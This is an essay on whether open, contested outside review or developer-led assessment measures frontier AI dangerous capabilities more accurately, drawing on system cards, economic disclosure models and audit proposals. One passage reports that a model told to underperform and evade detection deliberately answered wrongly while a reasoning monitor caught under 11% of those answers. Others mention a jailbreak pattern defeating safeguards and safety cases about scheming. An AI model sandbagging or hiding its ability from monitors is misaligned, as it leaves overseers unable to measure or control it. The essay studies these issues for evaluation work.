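# Open, contested review and closed developer assessment: which measures frontier AI capabilities more accurately

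## What a capability evaluation claims and what would make it accurate

Companies that build large AI models test each new model before release to find out what it can do. Much of the testing covers ordinary skills such as programming or mathematics, but some covers abilities that could help a person do great harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The company uses those results to help decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. A capability evaluation is a test or structured judgement of what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a working cyberattack and still refuse nearly every user who asks for one.

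The company that built a model usually also designs the evaluation, runs it and interprets the result. This is called a developer assessment. People disagree about whether the results would be more accurate if outsiders were free to test, object and publish. The question is hard partly because "accurate" can mean several things, since a single evaluation involves several claims that can be wrong in different ways.

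### From the choice of tasks to the system card

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a case in which most of the steps are documented. In May 2026, OpenAI still called its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) its foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, the company tracks three areas of danger: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which OpenAI has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. The lower threshold in biology, "High", is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

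Nobody can test that directly, since the test would require novices to make weapons. Testers instead start from a threat model, which describes how the harm could happen and what stops most people from causing it now. OpenAI hypothesizes that most people are stopped by a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit skill, which is learned at the bench and seldom written down. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls a test built on such a hypothesis a "bottleneck assessment" in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), its account of current practice.

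One of the resulting tests is TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which a realistic mistake causes the experiment to fail. The model has to identify the mistake and correct it.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI says it aims to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so the framework calls for the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available harness (the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions). Astra refused some of the biology questions, so OpenAI published two scores for each test, one as measured and one that counts every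 refusal as a correct answer.

A score means little without something to compare it with. Twelve experts sat TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI took the 80th-percentile result, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous level. These are the results for all four tests of the High level in biology:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra, as measured | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
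|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Under the framework, the results in such a table go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, who apply "holistic judgment" to all the evidence rather than a formula and can ask for deeper study. The group makes recommendations on safeguards, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. For Astra, OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above threshold, suspected that two had become too easy to be informative, and treated the model as High as a precaution. It then published the figures in the system card, the document that a developer issues with a model. These cards vary in how much they explain, and NPR's *This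 is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that details of how developers reached their results can be scant.

### A score, a verdict and an argument

The evaluation of Astra involves three claims. The first is that Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench. The second is that Astra meets the threshold for the High level. The third is an argument that the test results indicate a risk, because laboratory troubleshooting is what holds novices back, so a model that beats most experts at it could help novices make weapons.

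A simple setup error can make a score wrong. According to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one model scored 0.3% on a cybersecurity test because its server rejected an output limit, and 81.4% after the researchers raised the limit. Even when the software works, a score is only an estimate of ability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that reading a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

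A score is an accurate estimate when its bias and random error are both small. Bias shifts the result in the same direction on every repetition, as happens when a tester marks refusals wrong. Random error varies between repetitions, and more questions or more runs reduce it. One of OpenAI's tests of research ability consists of 41 real bugs from its own experiments, on which Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41. If each bug counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%. OpenAI placed this result below its threshold for High, but the card's text does not give that threshold's value, so a reader cannot tell whether the gap is larger than the random error.

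A test must also be valid, meaning that it measures the ability it claims to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways a test can fail to do this. It may cover only part of the ability, as when written questions about laboratory work leave out manual skill, or something irrelevant may affect the score, such as fluent wording that impresses a grader. Either failure can make the score too high or too low. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives reasons for both kinds of error. Standard tests overstate ability because they resemble the tasks that suit current training methods, and understate it because full elicitation costs too much to carry out across hundreds of tasks.

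A verdict is accurate if the model's full ability falls on the side of the threshold where the developer placed it. The threshold itself can be inaccurate. With twelve experts, an 80th percentile depends on roughly the third- or fourth-best scorer, and a different twelve might have put it several points away. Some developers reach a verdict by comparing the model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable one. Any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over into such a verdict.

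Sometimes the wording of a threshold leaves room for two answers. OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity requires, on one of its two definitions, that a model find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had concluded that it had. The evidence included a perfect score on a public benchmark that Astra might partly have memorised, strong results on a fresh set of 20 vulnerabilities, and working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, a security laboratory whose findings OpenAI printed in the system card, also saw Astra break into real browsers and phones, but observed no successful attack on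 fully hardened targets. More testing would not settle how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened".

Arguments about risk are the hardest of the three to grade. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, in which case a model that fails the test could still help an attacker in some way nobody measured. The score and the verdict can then both be right while the conclusion "safe to release" is false. Since risk is a matter of probability, the natural standard is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events an assessor gives a 10% chance should happen. Verdicts such as "cannot rule out" can't be checked this way because they don't state a probability.

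### A wrong verdict from honest scores

Suppose a model could reach 55% on a test with full elicitation, the threshold is 50%, and the tester measures 35%. The tester truthfully reports 35% but wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold. An auditor who reran the same software would get 35% again and find nothing to correct.

If a more skilful team adds 10 points, the score rises to 45% and the error halves, but the verdict is still wrong. Only an improvement of 15 points or more would change it. If the first score had been 45%, 6 points would have been enough. So evidence that a kind of review produces better scores does not by itself show that it produces better verdicts. Whether a better score changes the verdict depends on how far the first score was from the threshold.

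Developers can also correct the verdict without changing the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that any one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted hacking, asks developers to publish capability as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is not enough because tests for danger should find an upper bound. It suggests adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much better elicitation would raise the score. A buffer of 20 points turns 35% into "perhaps 55%", and the developer treats the model as over the threshold. A critic without access to the model could make this argument from the published figures. But the same buffer would also wrongly flag a model that measures 35% and could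 never exceed 40%.

It is unclear how large the buffer should be. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which differences in elicitation mattered more on certain tasks than differences between versions of a model. Testers also set very different limits on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists published limits of 16,000 tokens for a medical benchmark and a million for a mathematical one, and allows up to 100 million in its own hacking exercises. Raising the limit does not always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but substantially more tokens barely raised its success rate.

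Astra's tacit-knowledge result is the closest real case. The score is either 63.33%, below the 80% threshold, or 90.00%, above it, depending only on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra's actual ability is presumably somewhere between the two figures. OpenAI used the higher one, which effectively adds a buffer, though it isn't called one.

### Why nobody can look up the right answer

The example assumed the 55% figure. In practice, no tester knows what full elicitation would yield or whether they have reached it. A model might even hide its ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately gotten wrong. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence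 that it hides ability unprompted, but it does show that a tester could miss it if a model did.

Use after release supplies some of the missing information. The Frontier Model Forum notes that better prompts and tools may make abilities accessible months after launch that were out of reach at the time. If a user then gets a model to do something dangerous that the developer judged it incapable of, the developer's verdict was wrong or no longer holds. A lack of such reports is much weaker evidence that the verdict was right, because the model may be incapable, nobody competent may have tried, or somebody may have succeeded and not reported it. Use after release also reveals missed dangers more readily than false alarms, because a verdict of "above the threshold" brings safeguards that stop most users from showing whether it was correct.

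### Two directions of developer bias

A company has a reason to exaggerate what its product can do, because marketing rewards high scores. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the best for software engineering to date. Danger thresholds create the opposite incentive. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical, so a low score saves time and money. OpenAI had both incentives for the same model in the same week. A reviewer looking for exaggeration could easily overlook a dangerous-capability test that stopped too early.

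OpenAI's incentive does not prove that it distorted its results, and nothing in the launch post shows that it inflated a score. With Astra, the company accepted the expensive finding, delaying parts of the model's development and restricting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. An unbiased developer would do this, but so might one that expected outsiders to discover the ability within weeks, so the outcome alone does not show that OpenAI was unbiased.

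### Five features of outside review

Proposals for "open, adversarial review" usually combine five features that can occur separately. "Adversarial" here means that people contest a claim, not that they attack the model. The reviewers are independent, so their income and prospects do not depend on the finding. They have enough time and access to the model and the relevant documents. They are free to contest claims, so they can choose their own questions and the developer has to answer. There are several reviewers, with differing assumptions. The evidence, criticisms and replies become public, as far as safety allows.

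NPR describes evaluators that have some of these features but not others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, publicly disclosed the terms of its work on Astra, but it had four business days for the work when, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. Accenture, a consulting firm, is due to have employee-like access at Anthropic, but it also has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models encourage cordial relations. Plurality may be the scarcest of the five features. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have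 crossed paths in their careers.

In the 55% example, each of the five would help in a different way. An independent reviewer has no motive to stop at 35%, but may lack the skill or time to get further. Access provides the time and the tools. Several teams are more likely than one to include somebody who knows the trick that adds 20 points, if they do not all work the same way. A reviewer who is free to contest the result can object that 35% never supported the verdict, and publicity lets anyone who can read the card make the same objection.

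## The case for open, contested review

Much of the argument for outside review comes from academic researchers, who want to test commercial AI models and publish what they find. Specialists in safety assurance, who judge whether hazardous systems such as aircraft are safe enough to operate, make a related argument but want above all to examine the developer's reasoning.

The academics set out their position at an October 2024 workshop convened by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to Ruth Appel's account on Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, Humane Intelligence's chief executive, Rumman Chowdhury, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results. Many speakers wanted "safe harbors", which would stop companies from suing outsiders, or closing their accounts, for testing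 a system in good faith. Shayne Longpre and co-authors had also promoted this idea. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, added that AI has no settled rules about whom a researcher should tell after finding a flaw. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, proposed a reporting system with a process for adjudicating disputes, which would give critics more chance to respond.

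The safety engineers' support for open review grew out of the review of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe how six outsiders examined it. They want publication of safety cases to become standard, and they favour open review even if some of the evidence has to stay confidential. For confidential evidence, they think the developer should say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it.

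### Honest testers who stop too early

Barrett and colleagues are wary of a safety case that a developer writes about its own model, because the developer has conflicted incentives and is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look harder for evidence that fits what one already believes. Both can skew a safety case even when the developer is honest.

The model from the earlier example could reach 55% on a test where the threshold is 50%. Suppose a setup mistake shifts the score by 10 points and is as likely to raise it as to lower it, so the first result is either 65% or 45%. A team that hopes to stay below the threshold finds 65% suspicious, looks for a mistake and corrects the score to 55%, but it finds 45% plausible and reports it without checking. Over many such tests, the reported scores average 50% instead of 55%, and half of the verdicts are wrong, even though the team reported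 every result truthfully.

An outsider who wants to reach the opposite conclusion would check the results that the developer accepts. The DeepMind reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, a technique they take from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Each of them read the safety case alone and listed concerns before the group discussed any. They then searched the argument for "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the developer's conclusion. They also advise reviewers to decide which parts of a case are weakest before reading the developer's opinion on this, because they may otherwise adopt it.

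A hostile reviewer working alone would make the opposite mistake. In the example, such a reviewer would accept a score of 65% and investigate a score of 45%, and the reported scores would average 60%. For a model that could never exceed 45%, the same habit would produce false alarms. The argument therefore supports letting the developer and the critic rerun each other's tests, so that somebody has a motive to check every result, rather than replacing a biased developer with a biased critic.

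The size of the effect is unclear. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raised concerns that limited what it could support, but they spent about four person-months on it, and no neutral team spent the same time on it for comparison. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra work rather than the hostile mindset. The exchange was also fairly one-sided. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but it had no duty to answer the criticisms. The reviewers would have preferred several rounds of argument, and they acknowledge that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all.

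### Which errors averaging removes

Honest testers with no stake in the answer still make mistakes. They choose different prompts, give the model different tools and disagree about what counts as a success. Advocates of outside review expect a diverse group to do better than a single team because some of these mistakes will point in opposite directions. For numerical estimates, the size of the gain follows from an identity:

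*squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates*

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. To derive the identity, we write each tester's error as the error of the group's mean plus the difference between that tester's estimate and the mean. We then square this sum and average over the testers. The cross-terms vanish because differences from a mean always add up to zero, and rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity.

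Suppose the true value is 40 and three teams estimate 60, 50 and 30. Then suppose something, such as test questions that leaked into the model's training data, adds 15 to every estimate.

| | Original estimate | Squared error | Estimate plus 15 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 60 | 400 | 75 | 1,225 |
| Team B | 50 | 100 | 65 | 625 |
| Team C | 30 | 100 | 45 | 25 |
| Average of the column | 46.7 | 200 | 61.7 | 625 |
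| Variance of the estimates | 155.6 | | 155.6 | |
| Squared error of the average | | 44.4 | | 469.4 |

With the original estimates, the average misses by 6.7 points, which is better than any of the three teams. Its squared error is 200 − 155.6 = 44.4. After the leak, the teams disagree as much as before, so the variance is still 155.6, but the squared error of the average rises to 625 − 155.6 = 469.4. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the teams share. Here the average is also less accurate than Team C's estimate, which is only 5 points from the truth, while the average is more than 21 points away.

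Disagreement isn't valuable for its own sake either. Adding an estimate helps only if it moves the average closer to the true value. If a fourth team joins the original three with an estimate of 100, the variance of the estimates rises from 155.6 to 650, and the squared error of their average rises from 44.4 to 400.

Averaging is often the wrong way to combine results on dangerous capabilities, because elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. Suppose a model could reach 55% on a test where the threshold is 50%. If three teams measure 35%, 45% and 50%, the average is 43.3%, which is below the threshold, while the highest result meets it and is closest to the model's actual ability. But the highest result is trustworthy only once somebody has ruled out leaked answers and lenient grading, so the developer also needs a chance to challenge a critic's result.

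### Opposed parties and hidden evidence

A developer that finds something unwelcome may not mention it. Economists have studied whether rivals would reveal such evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider people who try to influence a decision-maker with evidence that the decision-maker can verify, so they can withhold evidence but not invent it.

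Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is shrewd and well informed. If a regulator knows that a developer has run a particular test and wants its model to look safe, it can assume that an unpublished result is the worst possible one. Any developer with a better result then gains by publishing it, so only the worst result stays hidden and the regulator's assumption is correct.

A less sophisticated regulator can be misled, and adding more parties doesn't generally prevent this, because two developers that both want lax rules may both keep quiet. According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition can make up for the decision-maker's lack of knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state the condition that, whatever the truth is, some party must want it known. If the developer hides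 a score of 55% and a critic can prove it, the critic publishes. If the critic announces a score of 55% on a test whose answers had leaked, the developer reveals the leak. The regulator doesn't have to be clever, because in each case somebody has the proof and a reason to present it.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider an earlier stage, when someone still has to find the evidence. In their model, an employer hires people to gather information that takes effort to find. The employer can't observe that effort and can base their pay only on the decision it makes. Suppose a regulator can restrict an AI model, release it freely or keep the ordinary safeguards. The regulator restricts the AI model if there is evidence only of danger, releases it freely if there is evidence only of safety, and keeps the ordinary safeguards if there is evidence of both or neither.

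A single neutral investigator is hard to motivate under these rules. If the fee depends on the regulator departing from the ordinary safeguards, an investigator who has found evidence of danger would lose the fee by also finding evidence of safety. If the fee depends on the ordinary safeguards staying, the investigator can earn it by doing nothing. Two advocates don't have this problem, since each looks for one kind of evidence and earns a fee when the regulator decides in that direction. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that two opposed advocates are better than one unbiased investigator, because the advocates either produce more information or cost the employer less.

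### When only the developer has the evidence

The disclosure argument is weaker when the developer controls the model and the results, as it usually does before release. A critic who has never seen the 55% score can't reveal it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, note that most earlier models gave all informed parties identical information. In their model, each party may have its own evidence or none, and a party with none can't prove it. A developer with a bad result can then pretend that it never ran the test.

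In a simplified version of their model, a regulator initially gives a 20% chance that an AI model is dangerous, and a certain test would settle the question. The developer would publish a reassuring result but hide an alarming one. If the regulator is sure that the developer ran the test, silence proves that the model is dangerous. If the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer ran it, silence raises the estimate from 20% to about 71%. At a 50% chance, silence raises it only to 33%. A public record of which tests a developer has run, even without the results, would therefore make silence much more informative.

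Extra critics can also make a developer less forthcoming. Kartik and colleagues find that when publication costs nothing and concealment brings no penalty, the presence of other parties doesn't change what each party discloses. When publication is costly, each party discloses less if it expects the others to disclose more, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with two parties than with one, even if the two have opposing interests. A party that withholds evidence to avoid the cost leaves the decision-maker with a less favourable view than that evidence deserves. But it can expect the others' evidence to correct some of that view, so it has less reason to publish its own.

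A penalty for concealment reverses the effect. A party is then tempted to stay silent only if silence leaves the decision-maker with too favourable a view, and other people's evidence is likely to correct that view. Kartik and colleagues cite Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Publication clearly has drawbacks for AI developers, since a detailed report may help attackers or competitors. If those drawbacks outweigh any penalty for hiding results, inviting more critics could lead developers to disclose less.

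Gentzkow and Kamenica describe another way competition can fail. Two drug companies each decide whether to reveal how well their own drug works for each consumer, and each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given person. Half of the consumers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy only a drug with more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company sells to 25% of consumers if neither reveals anything and to 34% if both do. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, because consumers who always buy choose the rival's drug when they learn that the first won't work well for them. Both companies therefore stay silent, though both would sell more if they agreed to be open.

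The outcome changes if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each would then want to expose the other drug's flaws. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. Competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the parties want, only if each party alone could produce as much information as all of them together. An outside critic of an unreleased AI model falls far short of that condition. Even after release, the critic usually can't run the version of the model that almost never refuses requests. Critics don't necessarily make matters worse, but the guarantee doesn't apply until they have access comparable to the developer's.

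The required conflict of interest is also only partial. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, find that competition fully reveals the truth under most zero-sum preferences, where one party's gain is the other's loss. But their parties can all run their own experiments, and a developer and its critics are not in a zero-sum contest, since presumably neither wants the model to help with an attack. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that the decision-maker in Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* can commit to payments that depend on the outcome, but usually no such arrangement exists to pay critics of AI models. The developer already has a large stake in release, and apart from a rival company it's hard to think of a critic with as much to gain from a restriction.

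So the economic models support more than freedom to publish. Critics also need access to the model or the developer's evidence, some reward for finding faults, and a rule that penalizes hiding results.

### What critics could not find in three model reports

Without such access, critics depend on what developers choose to report. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard that lists what a reader needs to judge a chemical or biological benchmark. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and all three authors settled disagreements together. They invited each company's safety team to object before they finalised the scores.

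Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but each met fewer on any single test. Google DeepMind's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, even counting partial credit, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met from 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions to 11 of 20 on one test of laboratory protocols.

Three of the missing items are ones a critic would need. None of the reports gave an example question, so readers had little basis for judging whether a test measured the right ability. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and outsiders could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recall of facts. No report fully described how the developer tried to elicit the model's best performance, so a critic could not tell whether a score of 35% reflected the model's limits or poor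 elicitation. None stated concretely what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's capabilities, which lets a developer reconcile almost any score with its conclusion.

Small details of a test can change how its scores should be interpreted. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the earlier o1 on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, so o3 appeared not to have improved. OpenAI used a version that asks the model to pick one correct answer. SecureBio's recommended version, published after OpenAI's report, requires the model to identify every correct answer and is considerably harder. On that version, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but readers could not have known from the report that the easier format might be hiding a difference. SecureBio could find out because it had the test and could run both models.

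Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other studies, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Still, it shows that a critic can use published scores to supply the human comparison that a developer left out.

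All three reports predate STREAM, so the companies did not disregard it. Reed and colleagues, who scored the reports against STREAM, had helped to write it. They say that reasonable people could score some criteria differently, and that three reports may not represent the industry. They have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. OpenAI's later system card for Astra is consistent with this, since it includes thresholds for the biology tests.

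When elicitation details are too sensitive to publish in full, Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer release what it can and give the rest to an independent third party, which would state publicly whether the elicitation followed best practice. Readers would have to trust that party's judgement without seeing the evidence.

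## The cases for developer-led testing and for confidential audit

Supporters of developer-led testing and of confidential audit agree that outsiders can improve capability evaluations, but doubt that public argument improves them much. AI developers mostly think they should lead the testing themselves and invite outsiders to check parts of it. Advocates of confidential audit would give outsiders far more power, including the right to inspect internal records, but keep most of the evidence private.

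### Why the developer may measure more accurately

The developers' best argument is that they can probably elicit more from their own models. A test usually gives only a lower bound on capability, so the most accurate tester is usually whoever gets the most out of the model, as long as the successes are genuine. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), how much a tester gets depends heavily on the harness, because models now use tools and work through long tasks instead of answering single questions. On OpenAI's simulated networks for hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long session as it grows. An outsider whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model. The developer is less likely to make this mistake, because its staff know the model and often built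 the software that suits it.

Measured capability also depends on the tester's budget. OpenAI cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government evaluator, in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI therefore says capability often depends on resources, so the 55% in the earlier example would be the model's full ability only for a stated budget. A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker. If each attempt costs $50 and 2% of attempts succeed, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider reporting the average cost per success alongside the success rate.

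Few outsiders can match a developer's computing power. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as a reason for having outsiders review the company's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, rather than repeat the experiments. But a 100-million-token test by UK AISI, which is also an outsider, suggests that the developer's advantage shrinks when outsiders have money and access.

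A developer's own staff can also test each new version of a model as it appears. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, want outsiders to have more time, but they acknowledge that a model may change a good deal in the last 20 business days before release. Outsiders may therefore finish a careful study of a version that nobody will use.

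Finally, open criticism can be dangerous. To prove that a developer had underestimated a model's knowledge of weapons, a critic would have to show a better prompt or answer, and either could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the transcripts of a company's own tests might contain information about particular pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards.

### Three functions for invited outsiders

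The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's member companies use outside assessors. It holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work but doesn't replace it, and it gives assessors three functions: examining the developer's own tests and conclusions (confirmation), testing the same claims by different methods (robustness), and adding skills or staff that the developer lacks (supplementation).

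| Function | Kind of assessment | What outsiders do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Replication testing | Rerun the developer's tests | Errors in tests that rely on methods or software the developer cannot share |
| Confirmation | Methodology review | Judge whether the tests measure the dangerous ability | Mistakes that appear only when a test runs |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Check the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion | Differences between the documents and what happens in practice |
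| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Test the model by their own methods | Abilities that they lack the skill or time to bring out |
| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Try to defeat the safeguards | Attacks that they do not think of |
| Supplementation | Specialist help | Design tests for the developer's own use | Errors in the developer's claims, which are not their task |

Methodology review is therefore one kind of confirmation. Outsiders examine how the developer tested, but they don't repeat the tests. A reviewer might notice that a test about pathogens measures only general microbiology, or that a hacking exercise mostly rewards puzzle-solving. The Frontier Model Forum considers such a review most valuable early, while the developer can still change the tests. A methodology review would not have caught the rejected output limit that ruined one model's cybersecurity score, because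 a well-designed test can still run on badly configured software. A team that replicated the test on its own server might have caught it.

The Frontier Model Forum also suggests matching the effort to the risk. For a model far below a threshold, it may be enough to confirm selected results, while a model near or above one might also need independent tests. This focuses scrutiny where a small error would change the verdict. But the developer's own score determines how close the model seems to be. A model that scores 35% against a threshold of 50% would get the lighter check, even if better elicitation would raise its score to 55%.

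### What invited reviewers can see and publish

Critics reply that invited reviewers see only what the company shows them, which can limit their work even when the company helps generously. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on eliciting a model's best performance and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own software for coding agents. Both measures should raise scores that would otherwise be too low. But if OpenAI's staff have missed a better technique, reviewers who follow their guidance will probably miss it too. Both sets of scores will then be too low, and their agreement will make them seem more reliable than they are.

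Reviewers also have to take some answers on trust. Before the release of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An attestation is more useful than no answer, but METR would have struggled to detect a mistaken one without seeing those results.

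The company may also control publication. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require evaluators to get written approval before publishing and treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Lucas Sato wrote on LessWrong that METR had removed from its earlier GPT-5 report details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the removals did not affect the conclusions, but readers could not check this.

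OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it does let some unwelcome findings through. Its own playbook reports that UK AISI found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. But outsiders can't count the findings that were never published, so published criticism can't show how much the approval rule matters.

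### Why an auditor may need private evidence

A company knows a great deal about its own model but has an interest in the result. Outsiders may not have that interest, but they usually know too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two advantages by giving auditors who are independent of the company deep access to non-public information, so that they can check its claims and practices. These auditors could choose their own measures of success and widen the inquiry if something looked wrong, which invited reviewers often can't do.

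Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency isn't enough on its own. A company may use a dangerous system only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer restrictions, so critics who test the public product may be studying the wrong system. Criminals and hostile states can exploit published details, which gives companies a legitimate reason to disclose less as models become more dangerous. As systems become more complex, it will also be harder to infer from an output how the model produced it.

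Even a correct finding about one model can give the wrong impression of a company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might correctly conclude that the public version of a model is well controlled, but the company may also have an internal version that has wider permissions and poses more risk. The company might also change a filter or add a tool after the test. Outsiders may not know about the internal version or the later changes.

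An auditor who can read the test logs also doesn't have to guess whether the developer ran a test, which addresses a weakness in the economic case for open contest. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, so that companies can't easily hide bad results by refusing. In audits meant to detect deliberate deception, they would also compare the company's declared use of computing power with its records, because an unexplained gap might point to an undisclosed model.

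Under this proposal, the full report goes to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public receives a summary of what the auditor examined, what it concluded and how much confidence the audit supports. The strongest form of the case for confidentiality is that wider publication would add little accuracy, because few readers have both the evidence and the expertise to find a mistake that a competent auditor missed. Brundage and colleagues don't go that far, since they see public disclosure as a baseline for audits to build on and think companies should publish more than they do now.

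### Which errors each level of access exposes

"Deep access" covers several arrangements, and each lets an outsider find errors that the previous one would miss. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed for testing. To see what each adds, suppose again that a model could reach 55% on a dangerous-capability test and the developer has reported 35%.

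An outsider with only the public interface uses the model as any customer would, and can refute a claim that the model lacks some ability if the released product readily shows it. But refusals and filters may hide much of what the model can do, and request limits may leave the score imprecise. If a model succeeds half the time, 50 independent attempts give a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, while 400 attempts reduce it to about 5. The result also comes too late to prevent the release. A private interface with higher limits, opened before release, solves the problems of timing and precision but not of refusals.

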